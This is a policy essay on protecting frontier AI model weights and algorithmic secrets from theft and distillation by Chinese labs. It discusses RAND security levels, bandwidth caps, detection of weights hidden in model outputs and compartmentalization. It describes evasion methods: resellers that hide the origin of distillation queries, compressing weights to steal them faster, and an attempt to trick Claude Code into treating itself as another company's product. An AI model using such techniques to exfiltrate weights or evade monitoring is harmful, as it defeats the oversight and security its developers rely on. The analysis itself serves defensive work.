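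The other is the skill to build the next model. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), Andrew Lohn, who also works at CSET, compares the problem to building an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the most advanced chips. Stolen blueprints help, but keeping the machine running depends on its engineers' decades of experience. Lohn thinks this protection is weakening because companies are writing down more of what their staff know so that AI agents can use it, and digital files are easier to steal than knowledge in someone's head.

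### How quickly stolen weights lose value

Stolen weights quickly fall behind the frontier. If the frontier advances 14 index points a year, a model that was the world's best when stolen would be 14 points behind a year later, which is more than the gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026. The thief's advantage over Chinese labs may end even sooner, because if Chinese models trail by four to eight months, Chinese developers will usually have something as good within that time.

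If Chinese spies had stolen Mythos Preview in April 2026, they would have had its ability to write exploits about five months before a comparable ability became available for free in Zhipu's model. They could have done a great deal of harm in that time, because the owners of vulnerable systems would not yet have had time to fix them. In the AI race, though, the theft would have given China only a five-month head start on one model, and the value of that head start would have fallen each month.

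Stolen weights may keep more of their value than this. A lab can keep training a stolen model or use it to teach its own models, carrying some of the benefit into later generations. An unreleased model's lead over Chinese models is also larger than the published lag. And a model good enough to do AI research would speed up the thief's own work, as in the AI 2027 scenario, though the thief's supply of chips would limit the gain.

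### The public record of theft

In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of taking trade secrets for China's benefit. According to Toner, he was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. He took the material in 2022 and 2023, and much of it concerned Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs. Toner points out that chip designs are of limited use to a thief without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. The case is good evidence that an insider can take large amounts of secret material over a long period, but weaker evidence that Chinese labs gained much from the theft.

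Toner describes two other thefts, neither of which she attributes to China. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. Much of that data could probably help someone train an advanced model.

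The OpenAI attacker found valuable secrets in staff messages, and the Mercor hackers found them at a supplier. Neither needed access to a model's weights, so stronger security for the weights would not have prevented either break-in.

Congress held several hearings on the subject in 2026. In June, lawmakers warned that China was stepping up its efforts to obtain American AI through espionage, hacking and commercial investment, as IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* (2026) reports. On July 21, the House Intelligence Committee heard from four outside experts. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would be looking at the frontier AI companies today. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden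 White House on AI, wanted counterintelligence to cover more private companies but also pressed for much stricter enforcement against chip smuggling.

Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), which covered the July hearing, mentions past Chinese thefts of data on military aircraft and recent accusations of distillation, but no theft of a model. As of early December 2026, no company or government is known to have publicly confirmed that China has stolen the weights of a frontier model.

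The silence is hard to interpret because major state attacks often stay secret, and the House committees' November report has a classified annex. But US agencies have been unusually willing to name Chinese companies over distillation, and a confirmed theft of weights would have made their case much stronger. That is some evidence that they have not found one, or at least not one they can reveal.

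Lohn thinks China also had limited motives for stealing AI until recently, but that those motives are growing. The best models have begun to give an advantage in hacking, and American companies hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws. In April he noted that outsiders could not try Mythos, so if China wanted to know what it could do, "they have to steal it". The lack of confirmed thefts so far is therefore not a very good guide to the next few years.

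### Learning from the answers

Distillation requires access only to a model's answers, so a lab can do it without a break-in. Toner explains that labs today use it mostly to produce training data, which is otherwise slow and expensive to make. AI companies also distill their own models, as Google does when it trains its cheaper Flash models on the answers of its larger ones. American companies object when a competitor distills their models, which breaches their terms of service.

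In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported that rivals had done so. Anthropic attributed the 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it said had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described one attack of 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. In April the White House accused China of industrial-scale campaigns. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said these campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

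The most serious accusation came on September 8, 2026, in a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy.

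The agencies also described how the companies get access to American models. American labs don't sell their models in China, so the Chinese companies buy access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. The companies spread their requests over many providers, switch automatically when one blocks an account, and check the quality of the answers in case the American company is tampering with them. To save money, whole teams share premium subscriptions. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to develop its own software, and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

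Some of the dates conflict. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But according to Epoch AI, some of the twelve came out after that period, including OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The first version of R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may just have stated the period wrongly.

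From the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, the agencies infer that distillation is the core of the strategy. But scale and sophistication are evidence of how much Chinese companies want the data, not of how much it helps them. Measuring the benefit would require comparing a model trained with the data to one trained without it, and the agencies report no such comparison. Sixteen million exchanges could be essential to a model's abilities, or they could just save a few months of work on training data.

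The Chinese government rejected the accusation the next day. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China's progress came from self-reliance and urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). She also said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, 2026, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) had made a similar complaint in May. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot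 and Z.ai did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment.

Beijing is right that the technique is ordinary, but that doesn't answer the more specific charge that these companies used false accounts and hidden resellers to train competing products in breach of their contracts.

### Whether distillation explains China's progress

Many people in Washington think theft explains most of China's progress in AI. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress that China's weakness in capital, talent and chips increasingly forces it to compete by illegitimate means. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Chinese can "never get ahead" because they distil American models.

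Toner disagrees. She accepts that there is strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies and thinks it clearly gives them a boost. But she thinks it is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up, and considers several other factors at least as important. One is that Chinese scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative", so it would be a mistake to make policy as if all their progress came from theft. Distillation also supplies data for only some stages of training, so the lab still has to design the model, do the rest of the training and make everything work.

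She relied on public information when she testified in April, and the agencies may have evidence she had not seen. What they published in September added names, methods and volumes but did not measure the benefit, so it does not contradict her.

There is further evidence that Chinese labs invent things. *America First*, by mtslive, reports that American labs have adopted several model design techniques that Chinese labs pioneered. It also concludes that Kimi K3 borrowed something from American models.

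### People, papers and open models

Employees take secrets with them when they change jobs, and Toner says this happens often, between countries as well as companies. China has tried to speed this up. Lohn mentions the Thousand Talents programme, which offers rewards to experts who come to China, and Operation Fox Hunt, which he describes as a means of coercion. He says American policies that drive foreign researchers away have also helped China. Most of this movement is legal, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much Chinese labs learn from it.

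Chinese labs can also learn techniques from published research, such as distillation, which Google researchers described in a 2015 paper. Western labs benefit too, since Chinese labs publish as well.

Western open-weight releases give Chinese labs everything they would get from stealing those models' weights. The benefit is now limited because these are no longer the best open models. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it scored about 140 on Epoch AI's index. Less than two weeks earlier, Alibaba had released an open model that scored 145. OpenAI's GPT-5, whose weights stayed private, scored 150 the same week gpt-oss-120b came out. Chinese labs could learn from how OpenAI had designed and trained its open model, but they already had a more capable one. They still make some use of such releases. The American agencies list gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family, among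 those that Moonshot distilled.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, add two routes that discussions of espionage tend to miss. Chinese labs buy reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring, and they use American models as everyday tools for their own research, as MiniMax did with Claude Code. The House committees likewise found that American firms help to supply the data that trains Chinese models. A supplier that sells to both sides may pass on a good deal of what American labs have learned about which tasks are worth practising.

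Securing the weights stops none of this, because customer queries, staff departures, published papers and data companies' sales don't involve copying the weights. A lab could reach SL5 for its weights and still face as much distillation as before if it kept selling access to the model. Closing these routes requires limits on customers, staff and suppliers, and protecting algorithmic secrets raises separate difficulties.

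### What it costs to stop distillation

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share what they learn with other companies.

Distillation campaigns are difficult to detect because they look much like heavy ordinary use. If a company has 10 million accounts and its detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones, it would flag about 50,000 honest customers, roughly twice the 24,000 fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported. Toner warns that companies will block legitimate work in this way and make their products harder to use. A company losing customers to cheap Chinese models has particular reason to worry about this.

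Altered answers carry the same risk in a worse form, because an honest customer who loses an account knows about it and can complain, while one who receives slightly worse answers may never find out why. Lohn reports that Anthropic code leaked in the spring of 2026 already contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product. According to the American agencies, Chinese companies now test the answers they get for signs of such countermeasures.

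Sharing information costs less, and AI companies already do some of it, but Toner says their legal departments advise them to limit it for fear of antitrust claims. She wants the Justice Department to make clear that such sharing is allowed. Lohn finds it uncertain whether the main American statutes on hacking, copyright and economic espionage prohibit distillation. Lawfare doubted that the White House's April plan would frighten Chinese labs much.

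The surest defence against distillation is not to sell the model, or to sell it only to customers the company has checked. That is close to delaying release, which is supposed to be harder to justify than security. Toner advises favouring measures that help against several threats at once, such as monitoring for misuse, over rules aimed only at distillation. Staff who look for distillation have less time to look for Chinese hackers who use the same models to plan attacks.

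### A different race

Lohn questions the argument's underlying assumption that China wants what America has. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine that the Chinese share America's fixation on the cutting edge. In his account, American companies are racing to build the most capable AI at any cost, hoping to replace much human labour and eventually have AI improve itself, while China is competing to have its models widely used. Chinese companies give away models that are good enough for most purposes and cheap to run, which takes business from American companies and weakens the influence the United States would have as the world's supplier of AI.

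Some of China's behaviour fits this view. It blocks American AI services, and when Lohn testified in April it had not bought any of the chips Washington had cleared for sale, even though its labs badly needed them. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which heard his testimony, also describes China as organised around open development and rapid deployment, while American labs bet on expensive frontier models.

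If Lohn is right, a stolen frontier model is less obviously valuable. It would be too expensive to run for most of the uses China cares about, and no Chinese company could release it openly without revealing the theft. It would be useful mainly for training smaller models, and Chinese labs can already get much of that benefit by distilling frontier models through ordinary access.

But Chinese labs may prefer reach partly because they have few chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, and is by far the largest open-weight model so far, according to scaling01. Its size suggests that Moonshot wanted more than a good-enough model. Lohn himself calls China's incentives mixed. He points to the billions of dollars' worth of chips that Chinese companies have smuggled in, and he expects the motive to steal American models to grow.

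### How much of the leakage is theft

Nobody has measured how much of the leakage comes from theft. mtslive cites one rough estimate of where Kimi K3's abilities came from, by the independent researcher Gavin Leech, but doesn't know how confident Leech is in it. The word "theft" also causes confusion, because American officials often apply it to distillation. If distillation counts, theft is a large part of what Chinese labs gain, but weight security can't reduce distillation.

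If theft means only break-ins and disloyal insiders, the public evidence suggests that it accounts for a small share of Chinese labs' progress so far. The public record of distillation includes millions of exchanges and several named models that used them. The record of theft includes one conviction, mostly over chip designs, and a few break-ins that nobody has publicly tied to China. The agencies' own claim also supports this view, because the more Chinese labs depend on distillation, the less of their progress theft can explain.

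The smaller theft's share of leakage, the less slowdown a security commitment can justify. The worked example of the break-even slowdown assumed that theft was 30% of leakage, so a commitment that stopped half the theft was worth a slowdown of up to 5%. If theft is 10% of leakage, the same commitment is worth a slowdown of only about 1.7%. That would still justify plenty of ordinary security, which may hardly slow a lab at all, but not much more on these grounds.

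Theft's share could rise, however. Chinese labs can distil only the models they can access. If American companies close off that access, or keep their best models to themselves as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, stealing the weights may become the only way to get those models. Premise 1 is weak as a description of how Chinese labs have kept up so far, but it is much more plausible for a future in which nobody outside the lab can use the most valuable models.

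## How well weights and algorithmic secrets can be protected

Premise 2 is that a security commitment cuts theft substantially. How much theft it can prevent depends on whether the thief is targeting model weights or algorithmic secrets.

### Why weights are easier to guard

Almost nobody needs direct access to a model's weights. Customers and most of a lab's own researchers need only the model's answers, which a server can supply without letting anyone read the file. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, compares weights to the secret keys that prove a website's identity. Billions of people depend on those keys, and a stolen one could be very valuable, but their owners usually keep them safe because hardly anyone needs direct access to them. Brundage thinks labs could guard their best weights in a similar way.

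At SL2 on RAND's scale, a lab gathers all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored servers. At SL3, its staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard. The weights are only as secure as the least protected copy. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI labs on defences against top state attackers. In *Security*, a conference talk in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers at some labs still kept weights on their own laptops, which SL2 rules out.

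### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are large files, so a cap on the data leaving a data centre makes them harder to steal. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever method they used. Anthropic introduced a preliminary version of such a cap in May 2025. RAND's SL4 requires the cap to be enforced in hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software can't lift it.

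Suppose a model takes up 4 terabytes and a thief inside the network can use the whole outgoing allowance.

| Outgoing data allowed | Time for 4 terabytes to leave |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary fast connection | 53 minutes |
| 1 terabyte a day | 4 days |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 40 days |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 400 days |

These times may be too optimistic. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing the weights could cut the time needed to steal them from months to days.

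A lab can set the cap lower when fewer people use the model. If 100 million customers each receive ten pages of text a day, the model's output is about 3 terabytes a day, and a cap high enough to allow that would also allow the 4 terabytes of weights to be extracted in a day and a half. If only 5,000 employees use the model at the same rate, the output is 150 megabytes a day, and extracting the weights would take about 73 years. This difference may partly explain why the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

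A cap on outgoing data best protects the models a lab keeps to itself, which are also the ones a thief would want most. But AI agents complicate this. Ten thousand copies of an internal model, each writing 50 tokens a second, would produce about 170 gigabytes of text a day, enough to hide 4 terabytes of weights in just over three weeks. In the task force's draft requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) suggest discarding the model's written reasoning and summarising its results before anything leaves the protected servers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a stricter setup in which the most capable model only answers very short questions from a weaker one, which writes the full text.

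If a model serves the public, a lab can check its answers for hidden weights. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) recompute the answers on a separate, trusted server and flag those the model would have been unlikely to give. In their tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing data to hide weights. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. They tested models far smaller than frontier ones, so a lab would have to check that the method works as well on its own models.

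### People, chips and buildings

A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from walking out with a disk. RAND therefore wants guards and searches for unauthorised devices at SL3, and at SL5 it wants everyone who enters to be supervised. Thiergart and colleagues would build the facilities to the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified information. These include double-door entrances that admit one person at a time and shielding against the faint radio signals that computers give off.

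Labs can also require several people to approve any access to the weights, and Anthropic requires two. A foreign agency that has bribed one engineer must then recruit or deceive a second, and each extra approach might be reported. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted on limiting it to the low tens, and others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable.

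Running a model exposes its weights in a way that approvals can't prevent. A lab can encrypt the weights in storage, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server may then be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a sealed part of the chip that the rest of the machine can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for use with real products.

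Two years later it was still unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth among the most important jobs in AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor to keep other software out of their memory, and that chip makers' security guarantees do not cover physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so a lab that wants them in 2029 has to press its suppliers now.

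None of these defences has to be perfect if a thief must get past several. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

### How far labs are from stopping a state

In 2024 RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It thought standard products and methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and some of the measures it listed did not exist yet. SL5 is meant to stop a state's top-priority operations, which may involve a thousand specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Experts disagreed about what would stop such an operation. A few thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder it.

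The SL5 task force, founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its draft standard of March 2026 but don't necessarily endorse all of it. Under the draft, a lab runs its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. That network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved code can run and hardware caps how much data can leave. The standard is mainly for labs close to automating AI research, whose models may be worth more as researchers than as products.

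The draft leaves three large questions open: whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect attacks planted in training data, and whether long-distance links between sites can withstand attacks by a state. If the links cannot, a lab may be unable to train one model across several data centres. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a national sprint to reach SL5, which also suggests that labs are not expected to get there by themselves.

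Labs were well short of this in May 2025. Thiergart estimated that most had nearly finished SL2 and were moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. This was her impression from working with the companies, and they may have improved since. The more than 100 controls Anthropic published that month were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

RAND's security level 4 (SL4) should stop a typical state operation, which RAND describes as involving about 100 people for a year and up to $10 million. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 such operations a year. A lab that kept a promise to reach SL3 would reduce the risk of theft by a Chinese company, but would have little assurance against theft by China's intelligence services.

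### A secret that fits in a sentence

The fullest evidence on algorithmic secrets comes from a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND. They recruited 20 specialists, half of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half of whom took part remotely in their own time. The specialists judged which kinds of attacker could use each route to a lab's secrets and how well various defences would work. The RAND team compared the two sets of scores to find where their draft security levels were too weak or too strict, and interviewed eight experts to check the results. Most of the participants came from security and only one was listed as an expert in AI research, so the study is better evidence on how secrets leak than on how AI researchers would cope with the defences.

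The paper lists 44 routes an attacker could take, 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on weights. Most of the six new ones involve talking to people or watching them, such as drawing an employee into conversation, questioning a former employee or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The specialists rated human routes as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. Even an amateur with $1,000 might exploit a leaked password, a badly configured system or a former employee, because these routes depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

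Algorithmic secrets are much harder to protect than weights because they are small enough to get past a bandwidth cap. A two-line training trick takes up about 200 bytes, or one twenty-billionth of a 4-terabyte model, and a complicated training system of 50,000 lines of code is only about 2 megabytes. Any cap that lets researchers do their work will let both through. An employee can also memorize the two lines, which leaves no record for an investigator to find. Former employees will still know them after the lab revokes their access.

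Even the most valuable secrets can be brief. Participants in the workshop said that the core idea of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Some secrets become apparent once the product is on sale. Outsiders could see that OpenAI's first reasoning model worked through problems at length before answering, and DeepSeek showed a similar approach a few months later.

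The study's main answer is compartmentalization, which limits each employee to the information needed for their own work. This reduces the number of people who can give a secret away. If each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them leaks it that year is 63% when 1,000 people know it and about 5% when 50 people do.

| Insight level | How the lab divides its secrets | Examples of other measures |
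|---|---|---|
| 1 | No formal division | Intrusion detection, private versions of AI tools for testing |
| 2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Exit procedures for departing staff, encrypted communication |
| 3 | Named compartments, each with a list of authorised people | Limits on copying text and screenshots, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Travel rules, soundproof rooms, remote work only from approved places |
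| 5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | No remote work on secrets, living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading labs may already have the level 1 and 2 measures for protecting algorithmic secrets, and could probably start on level 3 today. Level 3 would have hindered the Google engineer who copied trade secrets into a notes app. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a lab works far more than the same levels do for weights, and might need government help.

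### Which to protect first

Aschenbrenner would protect algorithmic secrets first. He thinks they are worth as much as 10 to 100 times more computing power, and that the next few years' discoveries are already leaking. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of these secrets would cost too much. He would rather companies and governments work together to secure weights, by funding confidential computing and publishing secure designs that any lab can copy.

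Brundage has the stronger case about what is possible. RAND's findings on human routes support his point that an employee can remember a secret and pass it on in a sentence or two. He adds that a secret is useful only with the hardware to apply it, and that governments can control hardware more easily than ideas. But the need for hardware limits the value of a leaked secret less than it seems to. Chinese labs are short of chips but have enough to train competitive models, and a method that gets more out of each chip is especially valuable to a lab that can't buy more.

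The evidence supports Aschenbrenner more on the value of algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also put algorithmic progress at about a threefold gain a year. But his figure of 10 to 100 times assumes that American labs stay two to four years ahead in technique and keep all of their methods secret. At his rate of progress, keeping every discovery secret for six months would be worth as much as having about 1.8 times the computing power, and keeping it secret for a year about 3.2 times. The second figure roughly matches what he thinks export controls on chips achieve. Real gains would be smaller, since some methods will leak anyway and Chinese researchers will discover others independently. The RAND study did not try to measure the value of any particular theft, so it does not show how much smaller.

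The two proposals are partly compatible. Brundage accepts that some secrets should be protected for a time, and Aschenbrenner expects private companies to be able to stop ordinary economic espionage, which is roughly what level 3 is for. A lab could bring its secrets to level 3 now and focus its most ambitious efforts on the weights, which a cap or a sealed chip can protect more reliably than rules about conversations can protect secrets. This would leave most secrets exposed to a determined state. The alternative is to protect the secrets at level 4 as well, but a lab probably could not impose that on its researchers without losing them.

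Automating AI research could make algorithmic secrets easier to protect. If software agents inside a closed network make most of the discoveries, fewer people need to know them, and protecting a secret becomes more like protecting a file. Lohn worries that labs are writing down more of what their staff know, which would make secrets harder to protect, at least until those records are inside such a network.

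### What partial protection buys

A defence that a state can beat may still be worth having. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) that better security makes theft more expensive, riskier and slower, and that the lab may have a better model by the time a thief succeeds. His interviewer objected that even a billion dollars is a small sum for China. Karnofsky replied that difficult operations often go wrong, and that a few failures might give the lab the time it needs.

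Delay helps most when it slows the theft of a particular file. If it takes 200 days to copy the weights out of the network, the thief gets a model more than six months old, and Chinese models already trail American ones by about that much. Rinberg and colleagues also expect that a model leaked over months or years may no longer be worth having. Delaying the break-in does not have this effect, because a thief who gets in a year later can take the newer model.

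A slow theft also gives the lab longer to notice. If the lab has a 1% chance of spotting the intruder on any given day, a theft that takes one day succeeds 99% of the time, one that takes 40 days succeeds 67% of the time, and one that takes 200 days succeeds 13% of the time. Detection still matters after the theft, because a lab that knows it has lost its lead can change its plans, and a government that can prove the theft can respond. Karnofsky thinks stealing a model without being caught is harder than just stealing it.

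The clearest benefit of moving from SL3 to SL4 is that theft becomes more expensive. A $10 million operation would probably fail, so China would have to mount one of its top-priority operations, with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND thinks even the most capable states carry out only a handful of those, and China would have to choose among several American labs and all its military and diplomatic targets. SL4 would help much less if Beijing has already decided to put AI first.

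Brundage's test is whether stealing a model costs much more than recreating it. Most American companies could pass that test against a rival with plenty of chips. China's labs are a harder case because they may be unable to recreate the model at any price until they have more computing power. Stealing it can therefore be worth much more to them than it cost to train.

Partial protection therefore gives premise 2 some support for weights even below SL5, provided the lab goes beyond SL3. The support is weaker for secrets, because there is no slow transfer to interrupt and a thief can keep using a leaked method for as long as it remains useful. Compartmentalizing information well can still reduce how many methods leak and delay those that do. Nobody has measured what fraction of all theft either kind of protection would stop, so the figure of one half in the worked example of the break-even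 slowdown remains a guess.

### AI that finds software flaws

RAND's levels reflect what experts thought attackers could do in 2024 and 2025, and AI is changing what attackers can do. In May 2025 Thiergart reported that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of Linux, the operating system on most servers. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview could turn such flaws into working attacks. IFP expects AI to help attackers with few resources. Stopping a small criminal group might then require SL3 defences, where SL2 was once enough.

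Defenders can use the same models, and a leading lab can use the best ones first. This could especially hurt state hackers, who depend on stocks of flaws that nobody else has found. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an older RAND estimate that such a flaw stays undisclosed for an average of 6.9 years. If AI can find most of these flaws in weeks, each repair destroys a tool that an intelligence agency may have counted on for years.

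Finding a flaw helps a defender only if they fix it. The 2022 breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier. Labs also depend on a lot of software that other companies write, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that AI-generated code may add new flaws faster than before.

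There is no good measurement of whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, but the answer probably differs for weights and algorithmic secrets. The servers that hold weights can run a small amount of approved code, and a lab can have its best model check all of it. Secrets are spread over laptops, phones, chat programs and suppliers' systems, where an attacker needs only one missed flaw. Better software also doesn't stop bribes or careless conversations, so states may target people more often as networks become harder to enter.

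A coding assistant that can read all of a lab's code may also show employees material from compartments they have no permission to enter. At insight level 4, RAND would ban assistants that run outside the lab's own systems. Assistants that run inside would still need the same access limits as their users.

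## What strong security costs the lab that adopts it

Even a defence that works can shrink the lead if it slows the lab's own research too much. In the worked example of the break-even slowdown, a commitment that halved theft justified slowing research by up to 5% if theft made up 30% of leakage, but by less than 2% if it made up 10%. Ordinary security can probably keep the slowdown near those limits, but protection against a state's best attackers probably can't at present, at least for a lab acting alone. The best-documented attempt to promise such protection is Anthropic's, which the company stopped promising unilaterally in February 2026.

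### How security slows research

Security staff and equipment cost money, but Brundage thinks slower work is the bigger drawback. If a lab gives fewer employees direct access to the model weights, some researchers can't contribute as much. They can still do most experiments through software that runs the model for them, but somebody has to build that software, and a researcher with an unusual idea may have to wait for a new feature.

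Compartmentalization means fewer people look at each problem. A team may never hear that another team has already found the method it needs, or has already tried the experiment it is planning and seen it fail. Repeating a failed experiment is expensive when it ties up thousands of chips for weeks.

Many of the delays are small. Anthropic (2026) lists the controls it planned in October 2024 for its more dangerous models. Laptops would run only approved software, and installing anything new would require permission. To get temporary access to the weights, an employee would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval. The security team would review changes to the company's infrastructure.

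If such steps take 15 minutes of each researcher's eight-hour day, they use 3% of researchers' time. Research would slow by less than 3%, because it also depends on chips, which would work as fast as before. If researchers' time and chips contribute equally, so that progress rises with the square root of each, research would slow by about 1.6%. That slowdown would be just small enough to accept even if theft were only 10% of leakage. Losing an hour a day would slow research by about 6%, which would be too much even if theft were 30% of leakage.

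Vetting could do much more damage. Brundage considers it unworkable to require security clearances for everyone, because so many important people at American labs are not US citizens. He calls the harm from some extreme measures "potentially infinite", because they could eliminate the advantage they are supposed to protect. They could even cause leaks, because a foreign researcher whom a lab forces out might take its methods to a rival in China.

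Security rules borrowed from nuclear weapons may also fit AI badly. People who maintain a decades-old weapon mostly need to keep it unchanged, while AI researchers constantly change their models and, as Brundage says, depend on conversation and easy access to do so.

Brundage uses a 50% slowdown as an example of what no company could accept, and says most security measures slow work far less than that. He gives no measured figure. Adopting all the measures at once would still be very disruptive, and annoyed researchers can leave for a nearby competitor. Companies therefore tighten security gradually and do as much as they think they can manage.

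### What ordinary security costs

A lab can reach SL3 and still work much like an ordinary technology company. SL4 and SL5 would change how it works, especially once it had to run its most valuable models on a network with no outside connection.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the ordinary kind of security is affordable. In May 2025 the company activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stronger protections against theft and misuse. Anthropic (2026) later said it had done this by itself and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had estimated that the security part of ASL-3 would take roughly 5 to 10% of the company's employees.

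Having 5 to 10% of staff in security does not slow research by the same percentage, because a company with enough money can hire security engineers without dismissing researchers. It would need many of those engineers anyway to protect customers' data. But Anthropic has not published figures on how ASL-3 affected its research speed, so "reasonable" is its own judgement. Unlike RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop disloyal employees, ASL-3 is not meant to stop many of the employees who could most easily steal the weights.

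Focusing on one promise can also draw effort away from other security work. Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy. He thinks the policy made the company improve its security faster, and he considers the company's cap on outgoing data a fairly good bet. But he worries that focusing on a few measures to protect model weights led Anthropic to neglect many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

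### A security promise that could force a pause

Under Anthropic's early RSP, once a model passed a capability threshold, the company could not continue as before until it met a stricter security standard. Version 2.2 had two thresholds for AI research. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic required ASL-3 security. One that could dramatically speed up AI progress required at least ASL-4 security, which was supposed to stop states from stealing the weights.

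If a model needed ASL-3 security before Anthropic had it ready, the policy also allowed a temporary substitute, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place. Anthropic thought it would rarely need the harsher steps.

This kind of security promise commits a lab to stop if its defences aren't ready in time. A lab that finishes them in time pays only for the defences. If it has to stop, a Chinese rival gains as much as it would from any other pause.

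| RSP version | Effective | Main change to security |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | More capable models require stricter security |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | ASL-3 names the attackers it should stop, and the lower standard, ASL-2, no longer covers distillation |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
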